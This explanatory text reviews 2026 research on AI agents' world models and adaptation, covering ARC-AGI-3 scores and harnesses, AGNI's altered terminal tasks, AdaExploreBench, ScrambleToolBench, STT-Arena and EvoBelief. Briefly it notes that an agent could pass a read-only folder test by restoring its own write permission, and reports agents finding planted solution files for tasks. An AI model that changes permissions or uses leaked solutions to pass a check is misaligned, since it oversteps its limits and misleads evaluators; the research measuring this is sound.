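ARC-AGI-3 also puts players in unfamiliar worlds, but they have to work out what counts as winning, as well as what their actions do, to get through a series of levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 game environments, all of which people solved without instructions.

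The score depends on how many actions the player uses. At launch, ARC Prize compared each AI system with the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time:

$$\text{score for a solved level} = \min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{\text{person's actions}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, and later levels count for more.

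The Decoder reported a best launch score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The main results since then, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, are:

| Model | Time in 2026 | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
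| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The early systems' low scores mean they failed most levels, because even a slow solution earns a few per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, which it called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly noticed what an action did but still misunderstood the game. GPT-5.5 also solved 15 public games by writing programs, but the games and software were different, so comparing the results can't show how much the programs helped.

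#### Keeping the model between moves

The last two rows of the table are for the same model on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard software, or "harness", lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move has to reconstruct whatever it left out of its notes each time it acts.

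Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. On the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while on the Provider Adapter it scored at least 98.4% at every level in that range. More reasoning before each move seems to have made up for some of what Astra lost between moves.

OpenAI had already made a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI's title says scores tripled, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

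Newer results come from the competition run by ARC Prize, which announced the winners on December 4, 2026. In the ARC-AGI-3 category, Yi-Chia Chen and Simon Frieder came second, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner and 11.9 ahead of the third-placed team. Their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives these margins but not the scores, so it doesn't allow a comparison with Astra.

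### A new model or old knowledge?

An agent can score well on a game because somebody has already worked out how the game works. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported at launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software handmade for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In Agno's *arc agi arcade*, a software vendor's own test, a small model's score rose from 37 to 96 after it received notes from a stronger model that had already played. The small model could read the rules in those notes, so it didn't need to discover them.

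Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing that game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, though no one can tell from the Witness results what data Anthropic used.

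The evidence that Astra built new models is stronger. It played games that ARC Prize hadn't published, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that it described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan. Astra probably hadn't memorised the solutions. But it, too, came after the format was public, and it may have recognised many of the individual rules from other games.

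An agent can reuse knowledge like this and still build a new model. In Wong and colleagues' account, people do both by taking parts from general knowledge and combining them to fit the new situation. Witness is a useful check because an agent that can only recognise familiar games should fail when familiar parts appear in an unfamiliar combination.

An agent could also write down the wrong rules, or ignore its written rules when choosing moves. Researchers could change a rule in Astra's notes and see whether its play changes accordingly, as was done with the internal board of the Othello network. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) instead checks the notes themselves, using small worlds whose hidden rules form a list of five to eight facts. A reader that sees only the agent's notes answers a multiple-choice question about each fact, which shows whether the notes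 describe it correctly, get it wrong or omit it. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts. An agent that receives the rules in advance must be able to succeed, so failure is more likely to mean that the agent hasn't learned the rules.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed mechanics and goals. One clear observation can therefore disprove a rule, which isn't true on a slippery floor. With Astra's abilities, the delivery robot might need only a few tries to work out how the doors in a new building operate. It would still need dozens of moves to detect a new floor polish, however well it reasoned, because the slips are random.

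## Do language-model agents notice a change and adapt to it?

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to process its invoices. The agent's training included a lot of text about software, so it starts with general expectations about how the company's system will behave. During a job, it also reads the results of its commands, and it may keep notes from one job to the next. Its model of the environment is therefore spread across its trained weights, its current context and any notes it keeps, and a change in the company's system affects each differently.

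| Where the knowledge is | Example | How the agent can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Programs can usually save files in their working folder | It can't, because the weights normally stay fixed during use |
| Context window (the text the model can read at once) | Saving to this folder failed a minute ago | New results appear, but older ones stay beside them until the job ends or the window is full |
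| Written memory | Invoices go in the folder "accounts" | It has to realise that the note is out of date and rewrite it |

The delivery robot could replace its old slip rate with a new one, but a language-model agent has to act on a few lines of recent text even when they contradict what it learned in training or wrote down last week.

### Breaking one assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what happens when an environment contradicts the expectations in the weights. Their agents work in a terminal, a window for typing commands, on jobs that range from sorting files to machine learning. A system called AGNI builds the tests in four steps:

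1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder.
3. AGNI alters the environment so that one of these assumptions is false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the scoring stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can still succeed with no notice of the change.

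An agent could pass the folder test by restoring its own write permission. Seven models attempted each version of each task, ordinary and altered, five times. The table shows their success rates on the first set, which has 140 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
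| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

On two other sets of tasks, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. AGNI deliberately breaks something the solution needs, so these figures measure how well agents recover from such a break. They don't show how often an ordinary software update would cause one.

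Scores on the ordinary tasks were a poor predictor of scores on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks but 13 points worse on the altered ones. GPT-5.5's score is harder to interpret because AGNI used GPT-5.5 to find the assumptions, which could put it at a disadvantage, and to check that the altered tasks were solvable, which could give it an advantage. Singh and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026 that GPT-5.5's results may be a poor indication of how Astra would do.

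### Noticing is not the same as understanding

When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the agents recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. However, the records of the agents' attempts suggest that most failures had a cause other than not noticing the change. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6% of its attempts at the altered tasks, identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%. For Grok-4.20, these figures were 80.0%, 55.3% and 47.1%. After recognising a change, GPT-5.5 therefore revised its strategy about 96% of the time, and Grok-4.20 about 59%.

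The description probably helped so much because it told the agents both that something had changed and what the change was. Testing agents with a notice that said only that the environment was different would separate the two effects. NS-Gym, the toolkit described at the start, already supports both kinds of notice.

The weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had just failed, and they gave up sooner. They took less than one extra turn on the altered tasks, while GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns. More reasoning before each command helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

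Another copy of GPT-5.5 produced the figures for recognition and revision by reading the records. It may be better at following reasoning in its own style, but that could hardly explain the whole gap between 96% and 59%.

### Practising on altered tasks

AGNI can produce thousands of altered tasks, so Singh and colleagues also used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The training used three sets of 8,000 tasks, and they then tested the model on tasks it hadn't seen.

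| Training | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent labelling each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Practice on ordinary tasks raised the first score by 21 points and the second by only four. Replacing half of those tasks with altered ones more than doubled the second score and barely lowered the first. In the last row, the agent also had to label each action as executing the plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues also tried three schemes that rewarded particular patterns of these labels. Two barely raised the score on altered tasks, and the third lowered it to 25.1%.

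Another training method, ECHO, raised that score to 26.3% using only ordinary tasks. But it also raised success on ordinary tasks to 68.7%, so the agent still scored about 42 points lower after a change.

The altered tasks in the test came from the same system as those in the training, so the test was a favourable one. The benefit may depend on how closely a real change resembles the changes used in training. On a harder set of tasks from another source, training on altered tasks raised success after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

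### When the agent has learned the old rule itself

In AGNI's tests, an agent starts each altered task from scratch, so it has never seen the read-only folder accept a file. It only has to give up the general expectation that folders accept files. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first works out a hidden rule, and then the rule changes without notice.

In each of the benchmark's 256 episodes, the agent receives a series of cases and chooses one of four responses to each, ordered from weakest to strongest. In a cybersecurity episode, for example, the right response might be stronger when there are more failed logins and weaker when the account is older. The agent doesn't know which facts matter, in which direction, or how they combine. Before each batch of cases, it can invent as many cases as it likes and see how well each response would have done.

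Partway through, one fact stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. For example, time of day might replace failed logins as a relevant fact, and older accounts might call for stronger responses instead of weaker ones. Wang and colleagues call this "drift", although it happens all at once. The agent's earlier experiments stay in its context window, much like outdated records in a replay buffer.

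Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8.1. Scores were only 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same throughout, so most of the difficulty lay in learning any rule at all.

But this average understates how much a change lowers the scores of an agent that has learned something, because it includes cases before the change and models that had learned too little to lose anything. Among the six models that had learned a useful amount, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, all six had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

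Wang and colleagues also asked the agents which facts mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. Some of these agents may have noticed that their scores had fallen without working out why. Others had an incomplete rule to begin with. For example, an agent that never learned that account age mattered can't notice when its effect reverses.

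The agents were also better at learning that a new fact mattered than at reversing their view of an old one. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

An agent can check for a change directly by repeating an old experiment. These rules involve no chance, so if the same invented case now gives a different result, the rule must have changed. Agents that repeated more experiments were more likely to identify the change. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated an average of 16 experiments per episode and identified less of the change than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which repeated ten. Wang and colleagues also forced models to run more experiments, but this didn't improve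 the models' scores. Leaving the completed cases in view raised scores by 9.4 points on average, which suggests that the agents could learn from good evidence but were poor at choosing experiments that would provide it.

### Following a chain of swapped names

An agent that notices a change can also waste effort by relearning what is still true. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 software tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9" for a tool that reads files. The agents had to discover what each tool did by trying it. In one version of the test, seven of the names moved to different tools between tasks.

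Suppose an agent has learned four of the tools. A reads a file, B lists users, C checks a server and D decodes text. Before the next task, each tool is renamed to the next letter, and the decoder becomes A. The agent now needs to read a file, so it calls A and gets decoded text. It can use the old names to decide where to look next. The decoder used to be D, so D must now belong to another tool. The agent could instead keep calling A because it believes something went wrong, or forget everything and test all 28 names again, which would take about 47 calls.

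| Name the agent calls | Tool that answers | That tool's old name |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decoder | D |
| D | Server check | C |
| C | User list | B |
| B | File reader | A |

The agent finds the tool it wants, the file reader, on its fourth call. The chain can close only at the file reader, which used to be called A. The agent has also learned the new names of the other three tools and kept everything it knew about the remaining 24.

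With seven names in the cycle, tracing takes six extra calls, while trying the other names at random would take about 14 on average. Each task requires four tools, and there is a 71% chance that at least one has moved. Toh and colleagues therefore estimate that an agent with a complete map should need about 4.25 extra calls per task (0.71 × 6).

After the first task, name changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 9.8 actions per task to 28.7, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.4 to 36.9. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because neither agent had tried all 28 tools during the first task, and the chain breaks at any tool missing from the map. But even when the next name in the chain was available, Gemini called it within three actions only 11.0% of the time, against 10.8% for a random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, against 10.6% for a random choice.

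But an agent can search inefficiently and still succeed. An agent completes an episode only by solving all five of its tasks. The table shows the share of episodes completed under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% |
| Meaningless names | 32% | 100% |
| Meaningless names that change between tasks | 23% | 100% |
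| Meaningless names, and 15% of calls time out | 26% | 100% |
| Meaningless names, and some tasks have a ten-step limit | 19% | 70% |
| All of these difficulties together | 3% | 0% |

The abstract reports the fall from 93% to 3%, but 61 of those 90 points come from meaningless names alone, not from change. Name changes lowered the average by another nine points, from 32% to 23%, although six of the models had already scored zero and couldn't fall further. Among the other nine, the average fell from 53% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes.

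Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a written memory for what they learned about the tools. This raised the share of episodes completed when tool names changed by an average of 14 percentage points. But notes can also preserve mistakes. With a memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often, although Qwen 3.6 27B called them less often.

In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the names had changed again and decided to delete its notes on the tools. Toh and colleagues present this as good memory management. But only a quarter of the names change at a time, so deleting the notes discards many correct ones along with the outdated ones. It also discards the old map that the agent needs to trace the chain.

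Cycle tracing may be of limited use outside the test, since a software update is more likely to give a tool a new name than another tool's old one. But the test still shows whether an agent can work out the consequences of a change from what it already knows. These agents mostly searched instead. More reasoning made their searches more successful but didn't make Claude Sonnet 5 follow the chain more often.

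### Old plans and ignored discoveries

Even an agent with correct information about a change may keep following its old plan. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STT-Arena* with 227 tasks in which something changes while the agent is working. For example, the price of a plane ticket rises after the agent has compared flights, or a delivery route closes. In some tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent succeeds by saying so.

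The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. No model that Hui and colleagues tested with repeated attempts reached 50%, even when one success in eight tries counted as completing a task. Agents often kept trying a step that the change had made impossible, such as sending a delivery along the closed route. Others noticed the error but misread its cause, for instance treating a new restriction as a typo. Others changed the plan successfully but stopped without checking that it met the whole goal.

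Training can change these habits. Hui and colleagues took recordings of successful attempts, had a language model edit out blind retries and add missing checks, and trained a four-billion-parameter model on the result. Its score rose from 10.6% to 25.1%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 27.2%. Training on the unedited recordings gave 23.1%, so the editing added only 2 percentage points, but it halved the number of tool calls. As with AGNI, the training and test tasks came from the same kind of generator.

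Agents can also ignore useful information when nothing has changed. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents would come across them. On terminal tasks, three models found the solution file in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of attempts at everyday jobs such as managing email, GPT-OSS-120B read that a certain command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

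Agents may sometimes leave such a file alone because using it would be cheating or because it looks like a trap, but that doesn't explain all the results. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents an additional tool for editing files, the agents became less likely to use the solutions they had found, and it's hard to see why an editing tool would make them more honest. More likely, the agents fell into a familiar routine and paid less attention to anything outside it. Narrow training seems to strengthen such routines. A model trained specifically on the everyday jobs solved more of them than one trained on varied terminal tasks, but it used the solutions less often.

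An agent's own abilities can change too, as when the delivery robot's wheels wear smooth. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) includes such a change in a grid game, where the agent's moves become less reliable after 100 steps. But the four strongest models' successful games lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of those games probably ended before the change.

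### A fixed general model with a local rule book

If the weights stay fixed, the agent needs somewhere else to keep what it learns about its environment, and a way to tell which parts are out of date. *EvoBelief* describes an agent that combines a fixed language model, which supplies general expectations, with two records. The temporary record describes the present situation, such as which objects the agent can see, and the agent clears it after every episode. The permanent record contains rules about how this environment responds to actions.

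Each rule has a condition, an action and a result that the agent can check. In a simulated household, for example, one rule is that an object becomes cool if the agent is holding it, stands at the open fridge and uses the "cool" command. The agent manages its rules as follows:

1. It proposes a rule when a prediction fails, or when it needs to know something before it can decide what to do.
2. It tests the rule in later episodes, either by chance or by running an experiment. The event that suggested the rule doesn't count as evidence for it.
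3. Once the rule has enough independent support, the agent can use it to predict and plan.
4. If a counterexample appears, the agent narrows the rule to the cases where it still holds. If too little support remains, it stops using the rule but keeps the evidence, in case the rule becomes useful again.

This is similar to WorldCloner's lists of rules, except that here the agent must confirm a rule before acting on it. It is therefore less likely to act on a coincidence, but it learns more slowly.

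The clearest test of adaptation uses the grid world described at the start, where the key that opens the door changes halfway through. Two versions add a hidden condition. The table compares the full agent with one that uses the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but can't act on learned rules.

| Version | No learned rules, before and after the switch | Revisable rules, before and after the switch |
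|---|---|---|
| The agent can lift the target box only with the door shut and its hands empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| The door opens only after a second, empty-handed try | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |
| Closer to what the language model expects | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |

In the first version, the agent did much better after the change than before it. It began with no rules and spent many of the early episodes experimenting. When the key changed, it had to replace the rule about the door but could keep the rule about the box. A full restart would have left it with no rules again.

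The researchers had used the episodes in the first two rows while developing the system, so those figures may be optimistic. On fresh episodes, the agent succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the version without learned rules. When the researchers prevented the agent from running experiments, it did no better than the version without learned rules, because the important rules never gained enough support.

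Rules about the environment also helped where nothing changed. In the simulated household, they raised success from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. In one task, the agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug while across the room from the fridge and never recovered, while the agent with them walked to the fridge first. Much of this advantage can come from remembering what happened before. When GPT-5.4 agents had a memory of past actions and results, the rival system WorldEvolver reached 72.4%, against 76.9% for the agent with revisable rules.

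In all these worlds, the agent acts through text and can decide whether to trust a rule by counting successes and counterexamples. That wouldn't work for the delivery robot, whose slips are random. *EvoBelief* acknowledges that random effects would require statistical tests instead of counts, and suggests limiting risk or requiring human approval for experiments that could do damage.
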